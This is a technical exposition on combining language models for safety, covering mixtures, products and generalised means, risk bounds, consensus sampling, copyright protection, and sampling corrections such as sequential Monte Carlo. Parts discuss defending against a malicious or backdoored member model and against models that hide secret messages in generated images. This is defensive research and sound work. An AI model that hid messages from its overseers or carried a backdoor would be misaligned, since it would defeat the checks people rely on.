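Averaging two models over whole replies amounts to choosing one of them at random and letting it write the entire reply. The risk is therefore the average of the two risks:

$$P_{\text{sum}}(U) = (1-w)\,P(U) + w\,P^+(U)$$

With equal weights this is 5.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the base model. A flawless expert would only bring it down to 5%. To reach 1%, the expert would have to write 91% of the replies, and the base model would then contribute very little. Chan and colleagues apply the same identity to the set of correct answers and conclude that a sum mixture cannot be more accurate than its best member. By the same reasoning, it cannot be safer than its safest member. (Averaging at every token gives a different distribution over replies, so the identity does not carry over exactly to practical systems.)

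A product of models gives a reply zero probability if any member does, however probable the reply is under the others. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice a member can make a reply very unlikely but can't rule it out. For example, if a reply has probability 0.1 under the base model and one in a million under the expert, the geometric mean is about 0.0003 before rescaling.

The plain product, with both weights equal to 1, is the distribution you get if the two models each write a reply independently and you keep the reply only when both wrote the same one. The chance that both write $y$ is $P(y)\,P^+(y)$, which is the plain product before rescaling. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from the case where the replies match. Even if one of the models is malicious, the other wrote the same text without its influence, which is a good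 reason to trust the text. But two models almost never write the same long reply word for word, so the methods below compare probabilities instead of requiring a match.

### From the minimum to the maximum

The sum and the product belong to a family called generalised means. For models $P_1, \dots, P_K$ with positive weights $w_k$ that add up to one, the family is

$$\Phi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,P_k(y)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

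The exponent $\tau$ determines how the mean handles disagreement between the models. Chan and colleagues prove that each member of the family is the best compromise between the models for a particular measure of distance. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each mean, with equal weights, to the three-token example from the first section, with each token now standing for a complete reply. The base model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.70, and the expert gives it 0.05.

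| $\tau$ | Mean | Before rescaling | Distance it minimises | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | Minimum | $\min_k P_k(y)$ | Largest value of $\log(\Phi/P_k)$ | 0.20 |
| −1 | Harmonic | $\left(\sum_k w_k/P_k(y)\right)^{-1}$ | $\sum_y (\Phi-P_k)^2/P_k$ | 0.23 |
| 0 | Product | $\prod_k P_k(y)^{w_k}$ | $\text{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,P_k)$ | 0.30 |
| 1 | Sum | $\sum_k w_k P_k(y)$ | $\text{KL}(P_k\,\|\,\Phi)$ | 0.38 |
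| 2 | Quadratic | $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k P_k(y)^2}$ | $\sum_y (P_k-\Phi)^2/\Phi$ | 0.39 |
| $+\infty$ | Maximum | $\max_k P_k(y)$ | Largest value of $\log(P_k/\Phi)$ | 0.40 |

For the four middle rows, the mean minimises the weighted sum of its distances to all the models. For the minimum and maximum, it minimises its distance to the furthest model.

Two of the cases have short proofs. For the product, the weighted total of the divergences is

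$$\sum_k w_k\,\text{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,P_k) = \sum_y \Phi(y)\log\frac{\Phi(y)}{\prod_k P_k(y)^{w_k}} = \text{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,\Phi_{\text{prod}}) - \log Z$$

which is smallest when $\Phi$ is the rescaled product, by the argument that gave the optimum under a KL penalty. For the sum, the total of $w_k\,\text{KL}(P_k\,\|\,\Phi)$ is a constant minus $\sum_y \bar P(y)\log\Phi(y)$, where $\bar P$ is the weighted average of the models. That is smallest when $\Phi = \bar P$.

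The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence explains the difference in behavior. $\text{KL}(\Phi\,\|\,P_k)$ becomes very large if the compromise $\Phi$ often produces a reply that model $k$ would almost never produce, so minimising it gives each model a veto. $\text{KL}(P_k\,\|\,\Phi)$ becomes very large if $\Phi$ almost never produces a reply that model $k$ often produces, so minimising it preserves every model's common replies, including harmful ones. A mean has the veto exactly when $\tau \le 0$.

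Chan and colleagues tested these means on tasks with right answers rather than on safety. In a word-sorting task, they combined Llama 3.1 8B under two different prompts. The prompts alone gave 37.1% and 35.9% accuracy. The minimum reached 43.2%, the product 41.2%, the sum 37.5% and the maximum 35.3%. The veto presumably helped because the two prompts agreed more on correct answers than on mistakes. To improve safety in the same way, the models would need to agree on harmless replies and disagree on harmful ones.

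### The overlap bound

How much risk can remain in an equal-weight product? Its probabilities are $\sqrt{P(y)\,P^+(y)}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_y \sqrt{P(y)\,P^+(y)}$. Summing over the unsafe set and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$P_{\text{prod}}(U) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{y\in U}\sqrt{P(y)}\sqrt{P^+(y)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}\sqrt{\sum_{y\in U}P(y)}\,\sqrt{\sum_{y\in U}P^+(y)} = \frac{\sqrt{P(U)\,P^+(U)}}{Z}$$

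The constant $Z$ measures how much the two models overlap, from 0 if they have no reply in common to 1 if they are identical. In the running example, the square root is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.001} = 0.01$. With an overlap of 0.5, the product's risk is at most 2%, compared with 5.05% for the sum mixture. Below an overlap of about 0.2, the bound is worse than the sum mixture's risk, and at 0.01 it is 100%, which is trivial.

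That last case can happen. Suppose the base model writes a harmless reply A 90% of the time and a harmful reply H 10% of the time. The expert writes a different harmless reply, B, 99.9% of the time and H 0.1% of the time. Each model gives the other's harmless reply zero probability, so the product does too, and rescaling gives all the probability to H. The product therefore writes H every time, and the overlap is exactly 0.01.

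Even with perfect overlap, the bound could not fall below the geometric mean of the two risks, here 1%, which is ten times the expert's own risk. The bound therefore cannot show that a product is safer than the expert alone. It does limit how much risk the base model adds, which is what matters to someone who wants the base model's knowledge. Giving the expert more weight lowers this minimum. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a risk of at most $P(U)^{1-w}P^+(U)^{w}/Z_w$, where $Z_w$ is the rescaling constant for those weights. With $w = 0.8$, the numerator is 0.25%.

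Overlap tends to shrink as replies get longer. If two models overlapped by 0.99 at every token, independently of the text so far, their overlap would be $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ over 100 tokens and 0.007 over 500. Kalai and colleagues point out that overlap may not shrink this fast in real text. Two models may prefer different punctuation, but each will usually continue whatever convention the text already uses, so the disagreement reduces their overlap once rather than at every punctuation mark.

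The log-ratio form has no comparable bound, although most of the practical systems described so far use it. The ratio of the small models' probabilities can be 100 even when both probabilities are tiny, as in the earlier example of rare tokens. If the ratio is 100 for a harmful reply that the base model writes 10% of the time, and the small models agree about everything else, the combination writes that reply about 92% of the time. A guarantee would therefore need a limit on the ratio as well as low risk in the two small models.

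### Copyright protection as a model

The idea of turning overlap into a guarantee comes from research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presents a method to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. The method splits the data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half. Each protected work is therefore new to one of the models, which would reproduce it only by an extraordinary coincidence. The method combines the models by taking either the geometric mean or the minimum of their probabilities.

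The minimum has an even simpler proof than the product. Since $\min(P_1(y), P_2(y))$ is never larger than either probability, the risk satisfies

$$P_{\min}(U) \;\le\; \frac{\min\big(P_1(U),\,P_2(U)\big)}{Z_{\min}}, \qquad Z_{\min} = \sum_y \min\big(P_1(y), P_2(y)\big)$$

This bound uses the safer model's risk instead of the geometric mean of both models' risks. $Z_{\min}$ is never larger than the product's $Z$, which can loosen the bound, but the bound is still tighter in the running example. If the product's overlap is 0.5, standard inequalities put $Z_{\min}$ between 0.13 and 0.5, so the minimum's risk is at most 0.75%, compared with 2% for the product.

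Vyas and colleagues give an example in which the veto prevents all copying. Two models each reproduce a different protected work half of the time and otherwise draw from the same harmless distribution. A sum mixture would still copy half of the time, but the minimum and the geometric mean remove both works and leave only the harmless distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound does not show this if both works are in a single unsafe set, because it then uses only each model's total risk of 50%. The bound correctly gives zero when it is applied to each work separately.

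In an image experiment, many copies of two pictures were added to a standard training set, until the copies made up about 2% of it. The rejection-based version of the method then drew images from a model trained on all the data. It discarded an image if that model assigned it a far higher probability than at least one of the two models trained on half the data did. None of 2,000 generated images reproduced either picture, and the filter discarded only 3.5% of the candidates.

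They also trained pairs of language models and combined them token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, the minimum could raise a token's probability above the safe model's by 0.228 bits on average, a factor of 1.17, and predictions improved slightly. If every token had this average value, the probability of a 100-token passage could rise by a factor of about seven million. That is harmless for copyright, because a model that has never seen a particular 100-token passage has a chance of roughly $10^{-97}$ of writing it. But it makes the guarantee useless for safety. Harmful replies are a large and varied set, and a safety expert may well produce one in a thousand tries, so the upper limit on the chance of a harmful reply would be seven million times 0.1%, which is far above 100%.

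Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that even copyright protection can fail when overlap is tiny. His construction stores each training work under a description of its ideas. When prompted with that description, the model trained on the half of the data containing the work returns it with certainty, while the other model answers normally and gives the work only a minute probability. The work is then the only output both models can produce, so the combination returns it with probability 1, the same failure as with reply H above. The construction is artificial, and Cohen accepts that the method may still protect well in many natural settings.

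### Consensus sampling

A product of models must always output something, so when the models barely overlap, rescaling raises the probability of whatever outputs they share. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting the system abstain. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, takes $k$ models, the number $s$ of those models assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of tries $R$. It does not require specifying which models are safe.

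1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and let it write a reply $y$. This is the same as drawing from the average of the models.
2. Compute the probability of $y$ under every model and sort the $k$ values.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ smallest values by the average of all $k$. Return $y$ with this probability.
4. Otherwise discard $y$ and start again. After $R$ failures, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. If all three give a reply the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. If one model gives a reply a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it 0.000001, the ratio is about 0.000006 and the algorithm almost always rejects it.

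The safety proof is short. Let $f(y)$ be the average of all the probabilities and $g(y)$ the average of the $s$ smallest. In any one try, the chance of drawing $y$ and accepting it is $f(y) \times g(y)/f(y) = g(y)$. With at most $R$ tries, the chance of returning an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the sum of $g(y)$ over $U$. For every single reply, the average of the $s$ smallest values is no larger than the average over any fixed group of $s$ models. Take the $s$ models with the lowest risks as that group, and write $P_{(1)}(U), \dots, P_{(s)}(U)$ for their risks. Then

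$$\Pr[\text{unsafe reply}] \;\le\; R\sum_{y\in U} g(y) \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}P_{(i)}(U)$$

The bound does not depend on the remaining $k - s$ models, so it holds however unsafe they are. If two of three models have a risk of 0.1% and the third always produces unsafe outputs, consensus sampling with four tries has a risk of at most 0.4%, while a sum mixture with equal weights has a risk of 33.4%.

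Each try succeeds with probability $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, so the algorithm abstains, returning nothing, with probability $(1-Z)^R$ after $R$ tries. Allowing more tries makes abstention less likely but weakens the guarantee, although the factor multiplying the mean risk can never exceed $1/Z$. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same distributions can improve the abstention rate or the worst-case factor without worsening the other.

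If a majority of the models are safe and overlap enough, the abstention rate is also bounded. With three models, two of them safe and sharing an overlap of 0.2, the rate is at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ tries, which is about 35% after ten tries and 12% after twenty.

With only a base model and one safety expert, the useful setting is $s = 1$, since $s = 2$ accepts everything and reproduces the sum mixture. Consensus sampling then draws from the same minimum that Vyas and colleagues use, but it can also abstain. In the example with replies A, B and H, the product always produced H. Consensus sampling with five tries produces H about 0.5% of the time and otherwise abstains, which makes it safe but nearly useless.

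### Experiments and limits

Consensus sampling is mainly meant to catch harms that nobody can see by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. In a synthetic test, Kalai and colleagues used strings of 64 random bits from three sources. Two were harmless, though one of these was slightly biased, and the third hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits. In 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets far more than short ones. The theory predicts this because a harmless source matches a one-bit secret by chance half the time.

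They then used Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources generated ordinary images for 30 prompts, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would reveal the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one try, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

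This was an easy case, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it very conspicuous. Here the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, broadly in line with the results. Seeing no failures in only 30 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

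Independently trained language models are a much harder case, because even harmless ones may overlap very little on long replies. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap where the format leaves little freedom, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. They also suggest building systems around a small trusted model, which would write the text while large models give it short hints or check its final answer. This reverses the proposal to have a small expert steer a large base model's writing.

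The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. A risk of at most 0.4% per reply allows up to four unsafe replies in 1,000 on average, and a user can collect them by sending many prompts. For the copyright version, Cohen proves that however small the permitted deviation per prompt, some models satisfy the definition and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set with enough queries. The bound also stops being useful once more than $k - s$ of the models fail on the same prompt, because at least one failing model is then among the safest $s$. The method therefore helps more against a backdoor in one model than against a jailbreak that works on all of them.

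### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor called reliable consensus sampling, which always returns a reply. It runs the same $R$ tries but remembers the rejected candidates. If all the tries fail, it keeps up to $s$ candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these it adds up the $k - s$ largest probabilities that any models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the highest total. The risk bound gains a second term:

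$$\Pr[\text{unsafe reply}] \;\le\; R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the mean risk of the safest $s$ models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback picks an unsafe reply, which can be close to 1. Because the fallback replies where the method would have abstained, a high abstention rate can now lead to unsafe replies. The proof assumes that most of the models are safe and treats the second term as negligible because $Z$ is above zero, but the factor $(1-Z)^R$ is negligible only when $R$ is much larger than $1/Z$. With $Z = 0.01$ and $R = 20$ tries, this factor is still about 82%.

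With a single try, the fallback returns the only candidate it has, so the method is a sum mixture. In the image experiment above, the method would return an image with a hidden number about 22% of the time with two tries, because the fallback selects the candidate that received the highest probability from any model. With four tries, it would do so about 4% of the time. Consensus sampling would abstain in these cases.

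The successor does much better in its own experiments, which simulate unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. With a safe majority, 82.9% of its runs ended with a reply from a safe model, against 20.4% for consensus sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 67.9% and 1.5%. But this measure counts every abstention as a failure, and consensus sampling abstained in 71.8% of the runs with a safe majority. About 72% of the replies it did return in those runs came from safe models. The measure also records only which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply was harmful.

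## Sampling studies: combining token by token and combining over whole texts

The risk bounds and the derivation of emulated fine-tuning apply to complete replies, but practical systems rescale at every token and so omit the factor $F(v)$. Several studies have measured the effect of this omission and tried to correct it.

### When two models share an opening and then diverge

Suppose a base model and a safety expert each write two-token replies. Both start with A half the time and B half the time. After A, the base model continues with x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time, and the safety expert does the reverse. After B, both always continue with z.

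| Reply | Base model | Safety expert | Token-by-token product | Whole-text product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| A, then y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| B, then z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The whole-text plain product multiplies the two models' probabilities in each row, which gives 0.0225, 0.0225 and 0.25, and divides by the total of 0.295, so it starts with A about 15% of the time. The token-by-token product rescales after the first token, where the models agree completely, so it starts with A 50% of the time. The models' disagreement appears only once A is already in the text. The product is then small for both x and y, but rescaling makes their probabilities add up to one.

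Suppose A is "Here is", x is a set of harmful instructions, y is a warning about them, and B is the start of a refusal. The token-by-token product generates the instructions 25% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the whole-text product and 5% for the expert alone.

The size of the gap depends on the weights. With weights of one half each, the whole-text product starts with A 37.5% of the time. The gap can also reverse. In the earlier example with an aligned model at weight 2 and its base at weight −1, the whole-text product was less safe than the token-by-token one. Sampling over whole texts follows the formula more closely, which helps only if the formula makes safe replies more likely.

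The token-by-token and whole-text products differ even when a single model is squared. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example with three possible texts: *ab* with probability 0.40, and *ba* and *bb* with 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.90, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives the opening *a* a score of 0.16 and *b* 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, so *a* is more likely. Squaring the first token's probability gives *a* 0.16 and *b* 0.25, so *b* is more likely. Squaring whole texts therefore favors openings with predictable continuations, which helps a stock refusal but equally helps a harmful passage with one standard wording.

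In all these cases, the cause is that the number the program divides by depends on the text so far. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that a text with a higher combined score can therefore be sampled less often than one with a lower score. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports that discarding unlikely tokens and rescaling the rest at each step, as DExperts does, distorts the distribution for the same reason.

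### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model. They adapted a task from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023), where the goal is to find text that is probable under two prompts at once. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The product of the two resulting distributions should favour physicists who also wrote books.

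They used beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial texts at each step, to collect 200 completions under the token-by-token product, then scored each completion under both products. The token-by-token product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words such as "a" and "my" are likely first words under either prompt, so they score highly in the early steps, even though the completions that follow them are improbable under the whole-text product.

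As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that states the combination directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-text product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product, the latter not statistically different from zero.

The contrast probably overstates the difference. Beam search had selected the 200 completions for their high token-by-token scores, so those scores covered a narrow range, which lowers a correlation. The experiment also used one pair of prompts and a very weak model. Still, the bias towards generic openings follows from the arithmetic, and it matters for safety because helpful and harmful replies often begin with the same polite phrases.

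### Importance sampling

Since no program can compute $Z$ for the whole-text product, importance sampling draws from an easier distribution, called the proposal, and corrects the result:

1. Draw $M$ complete texts from the proposal, for example from the token-by-token product.
2. Give each text a weight, which is its whole-text product before rescaling divided by its probability under the proposal.
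3. Choose one of the texts at random, with odds proportional to the weights.

In the toy case, a text that starts with A has the weight 0.0225/0.25 = 0.09, and the text that starts with B has the weight 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. Importance sampling exactly undoes the rescaling at every token, because each weight is the product of the numbers by which the token-by-token program divided. It divided by 0.5 at the first token and then by 0.18 after A or by 1 after B.

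The correction needs several texts to choose from. With only one text, the reply starts with A 50% of the time. This falls to 33% with two and 17% with ten, close to the true 15%.

How many texts are enough? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the answer is about

$$M \approx e^{\text{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{proposal})}$$

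and that this number is both necessary and sufficient. The divergence in the toy case is 0.27, which gives 1.3 texts. But divergence adds up over the length of a reply. At an average of 0.05 per token, 100 tokens give a divergence of 5 and require about 150 texts, and 500 tokens give a divergence of 25 and require about 70 billion.

The divergence is large when the target often produces texts that the proposal rarely produces. Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, and the combined distribution should refuse 90% of the time. With the base model alone as the proposal, the formula gives a requirement of about 360 complete replies, since most smaller batches contain no refusal to choose. A proposal that already includes the safety expert needs far fewer replies.

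With too few samples, an estimate of how often a combined model writes harmful replies also tends to be too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem for the probability of a rare event, such as a harmful reply. Let $D$ be the divergence between the target, restricted to the event, and the proposal. With $e^{D+t}$ samples, the average relative error is at most $e^{-t/4}$ plus a term that is small if the logarithms of the weights rarely exceed $D$ by more than $t/2$. With only $e^{D-t}$ samples, the estimate is usually below the true probability.

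### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling spends most of its effort on finishing texts that it will then reject. Sequential Monte Carlo makes the same correction while the texts are still growing. The version in Chan and colleagues starts with $M$ empty texts, called particles, with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** Draw the next token for every particle from the token-by-token product.
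2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the number that the product was divided by at this step. The weight falls sharply where the models disagree.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of $M$ particles from the old set, with odds proportional to the weights, and make the weights equal again. Particles with high weights are copied and particles with low weights tend to disappear.

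When every particle is complete, the program picks one with probability proportional to its final weight. The distribution of the result approaches the whole-text product as $M$ grows.

The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals $M$ if all weights are equal and 1 if one particle has all the weight. In the toy case with ten particles, five of which started with A, it is $2.95^2/1.29 = 6.7$. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of $M$, so the program would resample in this case, and most of the copies would start with B.

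The method still cannot look ahead, so it postpones the choice between openings until the models' later predictions are available. This works only while particles with different openings survive. If all ten particles start with A, changing their weights cannot restore B.

### Accuracy and running time

Chan and colleagues tested the method with ten particles on five kinds of task. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, all trained to follow instructions. In the main experiments, they combined one model with itself under two different prompts. They measured the share of probability on correct answers.

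| Task and model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Llama | 36.8% | 36.9% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| School maths, Llama | 72.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| School maths, Qwen | 66.8% | 84.8% | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Structured data, Llama | 83.3% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 45.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |

Across the 15 pairings of task and model, the product beat the sum in 14 and tied in one, but it beat the better of the two prompts in only eight. The gains were largest where both prompts did moderately well on the same questions. When one prompt was much better, as with Qwen on maths, the weaker prompt lowered the result. A small expert could lower a large base model's results in the same way, since the expert will be much weaker on many questions.

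For Phi-4 on word sorting, the better prompt and the token-by-token product both scored 26.2%, and sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5%. The entire gain in this case came from sampling over whole texts, although the error margins overlap slightly. More generally, accuracy for the product rose over the first few particles and levelled off at about ten, while accuracy for the sum stayed near the average of the two prompts, as theory predicts. Resampling often instead of never changed accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, so at ten particles nearly all the benefit came from the weights.

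The correction is slow. On the structured-data task, Llama alone took 0.33 seconds per example and the token-by-token product took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

The tasks above mostly have short answers. Evidence on longer answers comes from work on raising a single model's distribution to a power, which has the same mathematical structure. Karan and Du sampled from such a distribution by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random position onwards and accepting or rejecting each new version. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo instead. With Qwen2.5-7B and the fourth power, this method solved 71.5% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 62.8% for raising each token's probabilities to the same power. It took 1.61 times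 as long as ordinary sampling, while the rewriting method took 28.3 times as long.

These gains seem to have little to do with the target distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tested the same kind of sampler with 64 particles and found that the effective sample size dropped to about eight within 64 tokens. By the end, the particles shared only six distinct openings. The sampler was in effect keeping the most probable partial texts. A program that did this explicitly, copying the four most probable of 16 texts every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% with the Qwen base model, against 70.6% for sequential Monte Carlo.

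A fourth power is harder to sample from than a product whose weights add up to one, so combining a base model with an expert may take fewer particles per token of text. But the divergence still grows with length, and a reply of several hundred tokens is much longer than the outputs in Chan and colleagues' short tasks.

Talwar and colleagues also tested whether getting closer to the target improves accuracy. They fine-tuned models to match it directly, which came much closer than sampling did. This raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.4% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model but lowered it from 46.6% to 43.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. The method failed with the Qwen base model because the answers became far too short. Shorter texts usually have a higher total probability because fewer probabilities are multiplied, and a power above 1 amplifies this advantage.

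The plain product has the same flaw because its weights add up to two. Sampling exactly from a product of two similar models would favour short replies, which would help with one-line refusals but also cut short many useful answers. Weights that add up to one avoid this bias wherever the models agree.

### Working in bytes

Sequential Monte Carlo requires the models to extend the same text by the same unit. Chan and colleagues run it over tokens when the models share a vocabulary and over bytes when they don't. The conversion to bytes must account for partly written tokens. If the text so far is "hypot", the model may be partway through a longer token such as "hypothesis".

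Hayase and colleagues solve this by listing every valid sequence of tokens that covers the text, where only the last token may run past its end. They then add up the probabilities of the sequences that share the same next byte. The list stays short because the sequences differ only near the end of the text. To continue a given text, the method processes on average 0.72 more tokens than the ordinary model does, but a program that generates byte by byte processes these extra tokens at every byte. The converted model predicts text only slightly less accurately, with OLMo 2 1B needing 0.87 bits per character compared with 0.85 for the original token model.

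The token-by-token product depends on the unit, however. In the earlier example, the plain product gave "Sure" a probability of 0.25, "Sorry" 0.61 and "Well" 0.14. If the models work in bytes instead, the first choice is between S and W. S gets the combined probability of "Sure" and "Sorry", which is 0.80 under the base model and 0.90 under the expert. After multiplying and rescaling at each byte, "Sure" has a probability of 0.28, "Sorry" 0.69 and "Well" 0.03. "Well" loses most of its probability because the other two words share a first letter. The whole-text product doesn't depend on the unit, and importance weights computed over bytes restore the original 0.25, 0.61 and 0.14.

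Rescaling at every byte can still work well in practice. Hayase and colleagues averaged the predictions of three base models of one to two billion parameters byte by byte, with no further correction. The combination beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks, a result that the accuracy limit on whole-text sums does not rule out. Chan and colleagues, who used an approximate conversion to bytes, found that products of two different models sampled with sequential Monte Carlo beat earlier methods that average token probabilities across vocabularies. Sampling took 76 to 155 seconds per example with ten particles, compared with about a third of a second for one model alone.

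### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Another approach is to estimate the missing factor in advance. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, train a small model to predict the value of an unfinished text, defined as the logarithm of the average of $e^{r}$ over the ways the base model might complete it, where $r$ is the reward divided by the strength of the KL penalty. They start from an exact sampler that works by rejection:

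1. Draw the next step from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability $e^{\hat v - b}$, where $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the text including this step and $b$ is an upper limit on all values.
3. If the step is rejected, draw it again. Otherwise continue from the longer text.

If the reward is the logarithm of the safety expert's probability, the target is the plain product. In the toy case, the values of A and B are $\log(0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.45) = \log 0.09$ and $\log 0.5$. With $b = \log 0.5$, the sampler always accepts B and accepts A with probability 0.09/0.5 = 18%. It therefore starts with A 15% of the time, which matches the whole-text product, and it doesn't need to keep a set of particles.

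The sampler is exact only for the estimated values, and it is slow if most values lie far below $b$. Learnable Chernoff Baselines replace the fixed limit $b$ with a learned one that depends on the text so far. The value may exceed this limit with a small, user-chosen probability, so the method is approximate, but it accepts steps much more often.

Madhow and colleagues measure queries (calls to the pretrained model) as a multiple of the number ordinary generation needs. In a test with points in a plane, where the pretrained model earned a reward about once in 1,000 tries, the exact sampler used 69 times the normal number and sampling with the learned limits used 5.5 times. To reach a similar reward, best-of-N needed about seven times as many queries as sampling with the learned limits.

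They also tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C.

| Method | Average reward | Queries, as a multiple of ordinary generation |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of two | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Exact sampler, strongest setting | 0.923 | 12.60 |
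| Learned limits, strongest setting | 0.917 | 1.59 |

Across settings, the learned limits matched best-of-N with 20–40% fewer queries. The weak point is the value estimate. In the test with points in a plane, both samplers missed the ideal distribution because the estimated values were wrong, and the proven bound on this error grows as $e^{2b}$. The rewards in these two tests lay between 0 and 1 before scaling, but the log-probability of a 100-token reply can easily be −100, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything. The value model also has to be trained. For a test on new prompts, Madhow and colleagues trained one with about 82 million parameters on 410 prompts, all variations on a single sentence to complete politely. Covering the range of requests that a safety expert must handle would take far more data.

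## Guidance analysis and diversity measurements: how combined models lose variety

Multiplying models' probabilities can make the combined model safer but also repetitive. It can cause mode collapse, in which repeated samples concentrate on a few outputs even though many good ones exist. Most of the theory on how combining models causes mode collapse comes from image generation, where developers have for years used a formula nearly identical to the log-ratio form.

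### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. During training, developers add noise to real images and a network learns to undo it. In effect the network learns the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the direction to move a noisy image $x$ to make it more probable at noise level $t$. The two standard samplers are DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none, so the initial noise determines the whole image. With an exact score and small enough steps, both produce the same distribution.

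Image models that simply take a prompt $c$ as an extra input tend to produce incoherent pictures that match the prompt poorly. In 2022, Ho and Salimans proposed classifier-free guidance, which combines the score given the prompt with the score given no prompt:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

Setting the guidance weight $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary conditional model. Practical systems use a higher weight, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. Apart from the noise levels, the guidance formula is the same as the one for changing the strength of alignment after training, with the unconditional model as the reference and the conditional model as the aligned one.

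Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that in general neither standard sampler for guidance samples from the corresponding product of the two image distributions, $p(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$, although many people believed that guidance did. At each noise level, the guided score is the correct score for the product of the two noisy distributions. But multiplying two noisy distributions gives a different result from multiplying the clean ones and then adding noise, so following these scores down to zero noise does not lead to the product of the clean distributions.

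Bradley and Nakkiran's first counterexample uses single numbers instead of images. Both distributions are normal with mean 0, and the variance is 2 for the unconditional one and 1 for the conditional one. The inverse variance of a product of normal distributions is the sum of their inverse variances, weighted by the exponents, which here is $\gamma + (1-\gamma)/2 = (\gamma+1)/2$. They solved both samplers exactly and found that DDPM produces a variance of $(2 - 2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma - 1)$ and DDIM a variance of $2^{1-\gamma}$.

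| Guidance weight | Variance of the product | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

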